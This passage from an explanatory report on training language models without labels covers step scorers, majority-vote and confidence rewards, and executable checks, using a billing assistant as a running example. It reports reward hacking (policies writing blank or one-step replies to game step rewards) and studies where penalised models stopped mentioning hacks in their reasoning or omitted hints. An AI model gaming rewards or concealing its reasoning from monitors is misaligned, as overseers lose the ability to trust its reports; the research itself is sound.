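They then trained a judge on these labels with reinforcement learning. The judge writes its reasoning about a step before giving a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label. For one small model, the simple rule had labelled 70.2 per cent of steps good, so a judge could earn most of the reward by approving nearly every step. The researchers discarded enough steps labelled good to make the two classes equal in size, and found this essential for stable training. They report that the resulting judge classified steps more accurately than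 scorers trained with supervised fine-tuning.

None of these methods works directly on the billing log. The developers could sample 16 completions from the middle of a logged chain, but without an expected answer they couldn't count how many were correct. People could annotate the steps, but that would probably cost more than correcting the replies.

### Training a step scorer without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues train a PRM with neither step labels nor final answers. They start from the idea that a language model's next-token probabilities already roughly indicate whether a step is right. They show the model a problem and its first step, and instruct it to respond with a plus if the step is correct and a minus if it isn't. They read off the probabilities of the two symbols and rescale them to add up to 1. Then they insert a plus themselves, instead of letting the model answer, and go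 on to the next step.

Let $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ be the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. The score for the hypothesis that the first error is at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

Every step before $j$ gets a plus, and step $j$ gets a minus. The score for the hypothesis that there is no error is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps.

In a three-step version of the double-charge reply, the assistant writes that the account shows two charges for March, that the second is a temporary authorisation, and that it will therefore disappear within five days. The model might assign these steps plus-probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6.

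| Hypothesis | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First error at step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| First error at step 2 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| First error at step 3 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.11 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.16 |

The score $S(j)$ is the logarithm of the number in the last column. The best hypothesis is that the reasoning went wrong at step 2, where the assistant asserted something it hadn't looked up. The 0.6 for step 3 is conditional on a plus for step 2, so it means only that step 3 is fairly plausible if step 2 is true. Multiplying the probabilities can also give a different verdict from judging each step separately. If step 2 had a plus-probability of 0.55, each step would look more likely right than wrong, but "first error at step 2" would still be the most probable hypothesis, at 0.41 against 0.30 for no error.

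So far, the method is an AI grader with an unusual way of reading the verdict. Gadetsky and colleagues extend it by scoring many solutions together. They join the solutions, with their marks, into one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples when the model predicts the marks on later ones. The joint score is the average of $S$ over all the solutions. If the marks on the first few solutions are in sensible places, a capable model can more easily predict sensible marks on the next. Haphazard marks don't help in this way, so the joint score tends to favour verdicts that are consistent with each other.

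The most predictable pattern is a trivial one in which every solution in the text has the same verdict. The model then assigns a high probability to another copy of that verdict, whatever the solutions contain. The researchers found two such patterns, one in which every solution is judged wrong at its first step and one in which every solution is judged free of errors. They added a penalty that applies only when these two verdicts together account for more than about three quarters of the batch, with longer solutions counting slightly more. They tried several values of this limit and saw no significant difference.

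That remedy relies on an assumption about how common errors are, which could matter a lot for a production log. If 92 per cent of the billing replies are right and most of those have sound reasoning, then "no error" is the correct verdict for well over three quarters of an ordinary batch. The penalty would push the scorer to report errors that aren't there. A company could raise the limit or add more difficult requests to each batch, but it would need some idea of the true error rate to choose sensibly.

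The joint score only ranks sets of verdicts, so something still has to propose them. Trying every combination is hopeless. An average batch contains about 13 solutions with six steps each, which gives roughly 100 billion combinations. The researchers therefore train a separate scorer, a copy of the same language model with a small set of additional weights, which outputs a probability distribution $p_\theta(j\mid\tau)$ over the position of the first error in a solution $\tau$. During training, the scorer samples a position $j_n$ for each solution $\tau_n$ in the batch, the original model computes the joint score of the sampled positions, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring positions more likely. The objective is

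$$\max_\theta\;\;\mathbb{E}_{j_n\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau_n)}\left[S(j_1,\dots,j_N)\right]+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H\left(p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau_n)\right)$$

The entropy $H$ is large when the scorer spreads its probability over many positions, so the second term keeps it from becoming certain too early. With $\gamma=1$, the scorer was almost completely certain by step 400 and had the highest joint scores of the three settings tried, which the researchers regarded as over-optimised. With $\gamma=9$, its distribution stayed close to uniform and it learned little, so the researchers chose $\gamma=3$. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, against 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same solutions. Once trained, the scorer reads one solution at a time.

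The training data were the PRM800K solutions with their labels removed, so the training was unsupervised. The signal instead comes from what the language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had already learned from its own training. A high score means that a solution fits with that knowledge.

### How well the scorer finds errors

ProcessBench is a collection of model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which human experts have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Its main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy at locating the first error in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting correct ones. Gadetsky and colleagues compared their process reward model (PRM) with the same language model used as a grader that scores each solution separately.

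| Problem set, from easiest to hardest | F1, plain grader | F1, unsupervised PRM | First errors the PRM located | Correct solutions the PRM accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 44% | 89% |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 41% | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 35% | 55% |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 34% | 48% |

The gains are large, and the comparison is fair because both graders use the same model and prompt. The PRM's absolute accuracy is much less impressive. On Omni-MATH, it located about a third of the first errors and flagged errors in more than half of the correct solutions.

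False alarms would be a serious problem on a log where most replies are right. Suppose the company scores 1,000 billing chains, of which 80 contain an error, and the PRM performs as it did on Omni-MATH. It would raise about 478 false alarms. Even if it also flagged all 80 flawed chains, only one flag in seven would be genuine. At its GSM8K accuracy, it would raise about 101 false alarms, and still fewer than half of its flags would be genuine.

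Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct dates from 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably find many more of these errors. The table is therefore better evidence for the method than for what step grading can now achieve. The researchers say that their PRM may lag behind the best supervised PRMs on ProcessBench. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a scorer can be useful without finding the exact step that went wrong.

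They tested this by having the PRM choose among eight solutions to each problem, all written by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The PRM selected the solution whose last step it scored highest. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the selected answers were right 60.1 per cent of the time. A supervised version of the PRM, trained on the same solutions with their human labels, reached 60.0 per cent, and eight other supervised PRMs scored between 60.0 and 60.8. The highest possible score was 69.1 per cent, because at least one of the eight solutions was correct for that share of problems.

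So the labels made no measurable difference on this task. The result could also mean that all ten scorers missed about the same nine points of possible improvement. The benefit also depended on the size of the model writing the solutions. With 256 attempts per problem, the PRM raised the accuracy of the very small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 14.6 to 31.7 per cent, up to 6.9 points more than taking the most common answer. For larger models, taking the most common answer was already hard to beat.

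### Step scores as a training reward

Reinforcement learning tests a scorer much harder than choosing from eight solutions does, because training gradually shifts the policy towards whatever text earns a high score. Gadetsky and colleagues used their PRM and its supervised counterpart as rewards for three policies: Qwen2.5-7B and two models specialised in mathematics. They ran every combination three times, for 532 iterations each.

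To combine the scores of a solution's steps for training, the researchers used PURE, an existing framework that values a solution at roughly the score of its worst step. This removes the incentive to pad solutions with easy steps, which would raise the reward if it were the sum of the scores. However, the policy can still exploit the minimum by cutting a solution short, because removing steps from the end never lowers the minimum of those that remain. In the double-charge example, the worst step has a plus-probability of 0.3, but if the assistant stops after the first step, the minimum rises to 0.9.

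| Policy | Reward from the supervised PRM | Reward from the unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed around iteration 30 | collapsed around iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | collapsed within 50 iterations | no sign of reward hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | collapsed after several hundred iterations | no sign of reward hacking |

The policies that collapsed had exploited the fact that the reward didn't require an answer. With the supervised PRM, they wrote blank or nearly blank replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. In one problem, the task was to find the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$. The model correctly split the equation into two cases, solved neither and received a reward of 0.99. That score is right as a judgement of validity, because the step it wrote was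 correct. The billing equivalent would be an assistant that confirms it can see two charges on the account and says nothing else.

A follow-up experiment helps to explain why the unsupervised PRM held up better. The researchers trained another PRM by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but on labels that the unsupervised PRM had generated. The policy stopped giving blank replies and instead wrote its full solution as a single long step, so it received only one score. This suggests that the labels mattered more than the training procedure. The definition of a step also matters, because if a blank line marks the end of a step, the policy can change the number of steps by leaving out blank lines.

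Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished training normally with the unsupervised PRM and averaged about 47 per cent on three benchmarks, against 43 per cent after training on known final answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers had to report the last checkpoint saved before training collapsed. A company could have caught these collapses without expected answers, because replies became much shorter and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. A hack that affected neither would be harder to notice. Adding a reward for known answers on 10 per cent of the data didn't reliably help, and for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the supervised PRM, the collapse came earlier.

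Some researchers have failed to get a useful signal from step rewards. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three small models on puzzles that required long chains of price equations or if-then rules. In half of the puzzles, the researchers had altered or removed a premise so that the conclusion no longer followed, and the right response was to say so. The billing assistant is in a similar position when a customer asks about a charge it can't look up.

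Liu and colleagues tried splitting the reasoning at sentences, line breaks and explicit step markers. They scored the steps with an AI grader, with rules that matched intermediate values, or by the model's uncertainty, and combined the scores with the reward for the final answer in several ways. No design gave a useful learning signal on either data set or for any of the three models. They mention these attempts in a short appendix without figures, so it is hard to say how close any of them came to working. Missing labels were probably not the main obstacle, because the researchers had generated the puzzles themselves and knew the correct intermediate values.

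A more likely obstacle is that the models were too weak at the start. Before training, they solved fewer than 1 per cent of the answerable equation puzzles, so there were hardly any good reasoning chains to reinforce. When rewarded only for final answers, all three learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for exactly half of the equation puzzles. Inserting a correct derivation into every group of sampled solutions raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on the equation puzzles from 50 to 99 per cent, but this requires complete worked solutions, which a production log lacks.

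In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) got step rewards to work on problems that were initially too hard for the model. They selected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts, and used a copy of the same model as a judge to grade its partial solutions on a five-point scale. The reward for each later step was the change in grade since the previous step. The model improved more than it did with supervised fine-tuning or with rewards for final answers only. The judge was no better at mathematics than the model being trained, but it could compare each attempt with a human-written solution that the model didn't have. For a billing judge, the nearest substitute for that solution would be the refund policy and the customer's payment record.

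### When training changes only what the model writes

Any reward for reasoning steps trains the assistant to write reasoning that scores well. Suppose the assistant writes, "I'll assume this is an authorisation, because checking would take another call." A good step scorer would give that step a low score. The assistant can then raise its score by learning to check, or by learning to make the same assumption without writing it down.

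Google observed the second outcome by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but the features of solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

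If the last two measures count roughly the same thing, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The run with the penalty was small and didn't feed into any production model, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other systems. A PRM differs from a penalty on shortcuts because it can also reward better reasoning, but it gives the model the same incentive to leave out a sentence that would lower its score.

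Models can omit important influences from their reasoning even when nobody penalises them for mentioning any. *Inference-Time-Compute* (Chua and Evans, 2025) describes a standard test that adds a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches its answer to D, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports on a similar experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. Hints that pointed to wrong answers swayed the models, which frequently left the hints out of their reasoning. A step scorer given such reasoning has no way to detect that the argument for D came after the choice.

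The KL penalty may make this worse. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which models trained without the penalty hacked their reward and reasoned openly about doing so. Models trained with it also learned to hack, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem, possibly because the starting model would rarely write about cheating. The penalty would then discourage such sentences while the training still rewarded the cheating itself. A developer who keeps the penalty shouldn't expect the written reasoning to reveal what the model is exploiting.

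### From mathematics to billing support

On the billing log, a step scorer probably fails most often by accepting valid reasoning from a false premise. For example, the assistant notes that a customer bought her plan 21 days ago, states that the refund window is 30 days and concludes that she can have her money back. The arithmetic is correct, but the window is now 14 days, and the scorer may lack that information too. Joint scoring could reinforce the mistake. If most of a batch is refund questions and many of the answers use the same wrong window, accepting it every time produces consistent verdicts.

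Giving the scorer the current policy and the results of tool calls along with the chain would let it check the premise against them. It still couldn't check facts that the assistant never looked up, but it could reasonably mark down any claim about an account that no tool result supports.

Step scores are most useful in the opposite case, when wrong steps lead to a right answer. Suppose the assistant opens another customer's invoice by mistake, finds a monthly fee of 42 dollars and quotes it. Both customers happen to be on the same plan, so the fee is correct. Comparing the reply with the expected answer would reward it and reinforce a habit that will produce wrong fees for other customers. A scorer given the account numbers should catch the error. Labels based on rollouts might miss it, since completions from that step would also end with the right fee.

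Little is known about how often a scorer would catch such errors outside mathematics. PRM800K and ProcessBench both consist of mathematics problems, and Gadetsky and colleagues instructed their model to act as a strict judge of mathematical reasoning. Liu and colleagues also used logic puzzles, but the prompts contain every fact needed to solve them. Xiang and colleagues also ran some experiments in mixed domains, again with reference answers. A careful reader can usually decide whether a step in a mathematics problem is valid from the text alone, but in billing support this often requires a payment record or a policy page.

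A company could measure how well a scorer finds faulty steps in its own data by having experts mark the first faulty step in a few hundred logged chains and comparing their marks with the scorer's. If 8 per cent of chains are flawed, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 16 flawed chains. If the scorer found 8 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 28 and 72 per cent. To collect more flawed chains, the experts would also need to mark a batch of replies that customers complained about.

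## Rewarding a model for its own agreement or confidence

Instead of training and running a second model as a step scorer, a developer can compute a reward directly from the outputs of the model being trained. This is called an intrinsic reward. It needs no expected answers, ratings or grader, so a company could in principle compute it for every request in its log. One family of intrinsic rewards favours replies that agree with the model's other replies to the same request, and the other favours replies that the model writes with confidence.

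Models tend to be right more often when they are consistent or confident, and both rewards rely on this. Training on these rewards can destroy that relationship, because a model can become more consistent and confident without being right more often.

### Votes and probabilities

The best-known agreement reward is majority voting, which Zuo and colleagues used in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in 2025. The model writes $N$ replies to a request, and a program extracts the final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$. The most common answer, $\hat a$, then takes the place of the expected answer:

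$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a],\qquad r_i=\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

Suppose a customer asks the billing assistant how many days she has to request a refund, and the right answer is 14. The developers sample eight replies: four say 30, three say 14 and one says 28. As the most common answer, 30 wins the vote, so the four replies that gave it earn a reward of 1 and the other four earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so under GRPO the advantages are 1 and −1. The update makes the four wrong replies that said 30 more likely and penalizes each of the three right replies as much as the one that said 28. This makes 30 more likely to win the next vote, and by a wider margin. Once all eight samples say 30, the advantages are zero and the request has no further effect on training.

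Confidence rewards need no vote and no extracted answer. For a reply $y$ of $T$ tokens, three common versions are self-certainty, negative token entropy and sequence probability:

$$r_{\text{cert}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\left(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

$$r_{\text{ent}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

$$r_{\text{prob}}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

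Here $U$ is the uniform distribution over all tokens, so self-certainty is high when the model's next-token probabilities are far from even. The entropy $H$ is low when the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens.

### Why the most common answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where majority-vote training leads. They start from the KL-penalised optimum, in which each reply's new probability is its old one times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled. With a reward of 0 or 1, every reply that contains the winning answer gets multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$ and every other reply by 1. If $p$ is the total probability of the winning answer, its new value is

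$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each fully optimised step therefore multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, and $k$ steps by $e^{k/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.40 for the wrong window of 30 days and 0.35 for the right one.

| Step | 30 days (wrong) | 14 days (right) | All other answers |
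|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A lead of five points becomes near-certainty in three steps. If "14 days" had started at 0.40, it would have risen to 0.93 in the same way. He and colleagues call this sharpening. They argue that confidence rewards have a similar effect, but their proof covers only majority voting, and they only sketch the general version.

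The result assumes that each round of training reaches the optimum. Real training makes one small update per round, which covers only part of the distance, but the conclusion still holds as long as each update covers at least some minimum fraction of it. The result also assumes that the KL penalty is measured from the latest version of the model. If it were measured from the original model, the same reward would multiply the odds only once, and the probability of the wrong answer would stop rising at 0.64. In practice, measuring from the original model offers little protection, because developers set $\beta$ far below 1. When He and colleagues added a penalty with $\beta=0.005$, which would allow the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

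The assumption most likely to fail is that the same answer wins every vote. He and colleagues tested it on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per vote. The winning answer never changed in 50 steps, and on one problem its share rose from 6.6 to 99.0 per cent. Votes among eight samples, the number they used in most experiments, are much noisier. In the refund example, 14 days would win the first vote about 44 per cent of the time if no third answer is common enough to compete. When two answers start with similar shares, chance in the first few rounds may decide which one the model ends up with.

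### Early gains, then collapse

To test this on a whole data set, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes as the reward and once with the true answers. They tested both versions on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. Early in training, the model trained on votes did at least as well as the one trained on true answers. Its accuracy then fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising.

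The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the size of each update batch, the KL penalty and the number of samples per vote, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable choices, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Taking more samples per vote made the model collapse sooner, although it makes each vote more reliable. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger sample picks out the model's most likely answer more consistently, so training shifts the model towards that answer faster.

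The five rewards failed in different ways, mostly because of their formulas. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined gradually. Sequence probability produced very short replies, because every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. At 0.9 per token, a 10-token reply scores 0.35 and a 50-token reply scores 0.005. The two entropy-based rewards average over tokens, so the model learned to repeat itself. Adding 100 highly predictable tokens to a 100-token reply roughly halves the average entropy without solving any more of the problem.

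Training on single problems shows that little of the early gain comes from correcting mistakes. He et al. used a confidence reward to train a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems for 100 rounds. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

### Small training sets and wrong votes

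Whether the model collapses depends heavily on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. They attribute this to the model memorising isolated answers and otherwise changing little when it has few problems. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

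Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific mechanism, which also explains why a collapsed model often gives the same answer to every problem. Suppose each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and $z_i$ is the log-odds of the first answer to problem $i$. Some of the model's parameters affect only one problem, but others, such as a general preference for a particular number, move all the answers together. On average, training then changes the log-odds at the rate

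$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence, $F$ is the push that a vote gives towards the answer in the lead, and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem comes up less often. The second doesn't. If half the problems favour each answer, the shared pushes cancel, but a small chance imbalance will grow for as long as most problems are undecided. With few problems, each one settles on its own answer before this matters. With many, the imbalance has time to drag them all to the same answer.

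Ding tested this on a small Transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that had to judge which of two groups of digits had the larger sum. A version designed to have no shared influence never collapsed, and adding the influence back made it collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't give a reliable way to predict a safe number of problems. Measurements taken before training predicted the more common outcome correctly in only 71 per cent of conditions, and they usually underestimated the risk.

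The limit of 128 problems therefore applies to one model and one kind of task. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a language model trained on just 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. A shared preference is probably easy to learn when each answer is a single letter. A production log has a similar weakness if many of its requests are about the same few topics. When the model's answers to hundreds of refund questions all lean towards 30 days, the shared push favours that answer from the first step, even without a chance imbalance.

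Small sets do have a legitimate use in test-time training, where developers train a model on the problems they want solved, without the answers. He and colleagues applied TTRL to the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, the most common of 1,024 answers was right for 50.8 per cent of the problems. Afterwards, single attempts were right 68.1 per cent of the time, a difference of about five problems. If training had only made the model more likely to give its original most common answer to each problem, accuracy could not have risen above about 51 per cent. The most common answer to some problems must therefore have changed during training, presumably because practice on one problem helped with another. So the theorem describes a single problem well but can underestimate the accuracy reached by training on a group.

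Improvement on other problems doesn't require correct votes either. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong, and trained on those. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the true answers, yet accuracy on two separate competition sets had risen. In a smaller experiment, they trained on one problem at a time, using six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Two unseen problems went from wrong to right, but they were the same two that had already done so when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to correct.

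These gains can't have come from learning the voted answers. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the early gains to learning the correct output format. That seems plausible for a base model with no instruction training. A higher test score after majority-vote training is therefore weak evidence that the votes were right.

### Why some models last longer

Models differ greatly in how long they can train on their own votes before they collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not collapse. Larger models were no less prone to collapse, and Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B.

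They turned this into a measurement called the model collapse step, the step at which fewer than 1 per cent of the vote-based rewards agree with the rewards that the true answers would have given. For seven models, it ranged from 14 to 195 under settings chosen to cause collapse quickly. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning on true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training, so a developer could use it to choose between base models.

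The measure requires true answers, although He and colleagues say it doesn't. The training works without them, but the measure is defined by comparing each reward with one based on the true answer. On the billing log, the company would need some labelled requests or a cruder sign of collapse, such as the assistant giving the same answer to unrelated questions. The sample is also small, with seven models from three families.

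In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the property that lets some models train without collapsing. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With 1,024 training problems and majority voting, only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics showed lasting improvement. A general Qwen model improved on science for a while but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, whereas He and colleagues had found it one of the most stable rewards, though it produced little improvement. The two studies used different models and data, so the stability of self-certainty may depend on the setup.

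Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's solutions to mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's, so a shortage of varied solutions for training to select from doesn't explain why Llama was the weaker model. Llama lacked faithful reasoning, meaning written steps that support the final answer. An AI grader judged that the steps behind many of its correct answers didn't justify them. The best predictor of later improvement was the variety among faithful solutions only.

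They then tried to fix a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning it on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning let it improve under majority voting, while fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the improvement, but only when combined with fine-tuning on full reasoning. The comparison is well controlled, but fine-tuning on full reasoning probably also affects other things besides faithfulness, such as how well the model solves problems. This fine-tuning also needs labels, even though majority voting doesn't, because the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer.

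### Whether the remedies prevent collapse

Several groups have changed the reward or the update to keep a wrong majority from feeding on itself. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning*, mix the vote with a bonus for rare answers:

$$R_i=C\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a]+(1-C)\tanh(-\log w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of samples that gave the same answer as reply $i$, after an adjustment that can favour common answers. The group confidence $C$ is 1 when all the samples agree and 0 when they are evenly split. Training therefore encourages exploration when $C$ is low and favours the majority answer when $C$ is high.

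Without the adjustment to $w_i$, the eight refund replies have a group confidence of only 0.11. The rewards are 0.65 for 30 days, 0.67 for 14 days and 0.86 for the single reply that said 28. The method also shrinks the advantages of rare high scores, so the final advantages are about −0.46, −0.16 and 0.27, respectively. The wrong majority answer no longer gains, but the only reply that gains is also wrong, because the formula doesn't favour correct answers.

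On six mathematics benchmarks, this method raised a small reasoning model's average score from 40.6 to 45.9 per cent, compared with 45.4 for majority voting and 45.3 for training on true answers. The researchers tested no model larger than 3 billion parameters. During training, the model's entropy fell and its group confidence rose, which is consistent with sharpening. The method did somewhat better early in training, but it is unclear from these results whether the model would still be improving after 1,000 steps.

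The evidence is stronger for a method by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They observed that as majority-vote training collapsed, the number of different answers in each batch shrank until the model gave the same one everywhere. Their method still rewards each reply by the share of samples that agree with it, and refines that share with extra comparisons between pairs of solutions. But it excludes the tokens of the final answer from the update, so that training can change only the reasoning before it.

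Ye and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems, far more than the number at which plain voting became unstable for He and colleagues, and report no collapse. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3 per cent over nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9 when trained with true answers and 41.4 with majority voting. This comparison favours majority voting, because they used labelled validation problems to pick its best checkpoint before the collapse. The reward still comes from agreement, so the model can learn to write reasoning that leads to the popular answer. Excluding the answer tokens blocks the easiest shortcut but doesn't make the vote more accurate.

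Preventing one symptom of collapse is not enough. In Ding's experiment, a bonus for keeping answers balanced across the batch stopped the small Transformer from giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers now followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Timing also matters, since in the experiment with 64 multiple-choice questions, an exploration bonus that kept a varied model from collapsing could fail to rescue one that had already collapsed.

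Another approach, used in *Co-RL* (2026), has different models supply each other's labels, so a model isn't automatically rewarded for its own mistakes. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but two assistants that both learned the 30-day window from the same old policy page would confirm each other's error. Yang and colleagues conclude that several other safeguards, such as filtering out uncertain votes, also reduce the tendency to confirm errors but still base the reward on the model's own answers.

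### Why support replies are a poor fit

Agreement measures what a model already tends to answer, and a confidence reward measures how predictable the model finds its own text. Both are often useful hints in mathematics, because wrong attempts tend to give many different answers. In billing support, wrong replies often agree with each other. If the assistant doesn't look up the account, it explains a double charge as a temporary authorisation 80 per cent of the time, whichever customer is asking. The other 20 per cent of its replies offer to open a refund case, which some customers need because their second charge is a genuine duplicate. With $\beta=1$, three steps of majority-vote training would raise the share of authorisation replies to 99 per cent, and almost no customers would be offered a refund case, including those who need one.

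Most support replies also have no short answer to vote on. Eight replies to one complaint will probably all be worded differently, so a program that looks for exact matches gives each one vote. It then has to pick one arbitrarily to reward, and the update makes the other seven less likely. Developers can group replies by meaning instead, but they have to decide which differences matter. Two replies may give the same reason for a charge but differ on whether the customer will get her money back. If the grouping ignores the refund, the vote will reward a reply's promise of one along with its explanation of the charge.

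Confidence rewards avoid the voting problem because a program can compute them for any text. However, a stock apology is far more predictable than the date and amount of a particular charge, so these rewards would tend to favour replies that apologise at length and give no specific details.

Voting is more practical for short fields, such as a ticket's category or the number of days in a refund window. Even for these, a company might do better to use the votes to choose which requests to send to its experts. If eight samples split between 14 and 30 days, the model's answer is clearly uncertain, and one expert label would do more to settle it than another round of voting. But if all eight samples give the same wrong answer, the vote won't reveal the error, so the company would still need to label some requests at random.

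## Rewards from executable checks and AI graders

An executable check is a procedure that accepts or rejects a reply without comparing it with a stored answer, and its result can serve as a reward. For example, a program that compares a customer's purchase date with the current refund rule can catch a wrong answer even when all of the model's samples agree on it. When no program can check a reply, developers often ask a language model to grade it. A reply that passes an executable check has the property the check tests, but an AI grader can pass a reply that lacks the property it was asked to look for.

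### Why checking can be easier than answering

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 4, 7 and 25 and the target is 53, one solution is 4 × 7 + 25. With four numbers, there are up to 7,680 expressions to try (24 orders, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place the brackets), but checking a proposed solution takes a single calculation. He et al. give other examples of problems that are harder to solve than to check. Finding the integral of a function can be hard, but a program can test a proposed integral numerically at a few points. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that the proof-checking language Lean can verify in seconds.

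Some researchers expect executable checks to support much longer training than intrinsic rewards, because a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. But the reward also depends on what the developers chose to test. A stronger model is better at finding replies that pass the tests without being good, so a fixed set of tests can become a worse reward during training.

In much of billing support, checking an answer is also no easier than producing it. To answer the double-charge question, the assistant has to look up the status of the second charge, and so does a program that checks the answer. The check is still useful because the program always does the lookup, whereas the assistant sometimes guesses.

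### Checks without a stored answer

The most familiar executable check is to run code that the model has written. Some tests need no stored expected output. For example, a sorting function should return the same items it received, in sorted order, and a program can confirm both for any list.

Other checks test whether the answer meets the conditions in the problem. For example, a customer who owes 126 dollars might ask to pay in three instalments of at most 50 dollars each. Many plans would work, so there is no single expected answer, but a program can check that the instalments add up to 126 dollars and that none is over 50 dollars.

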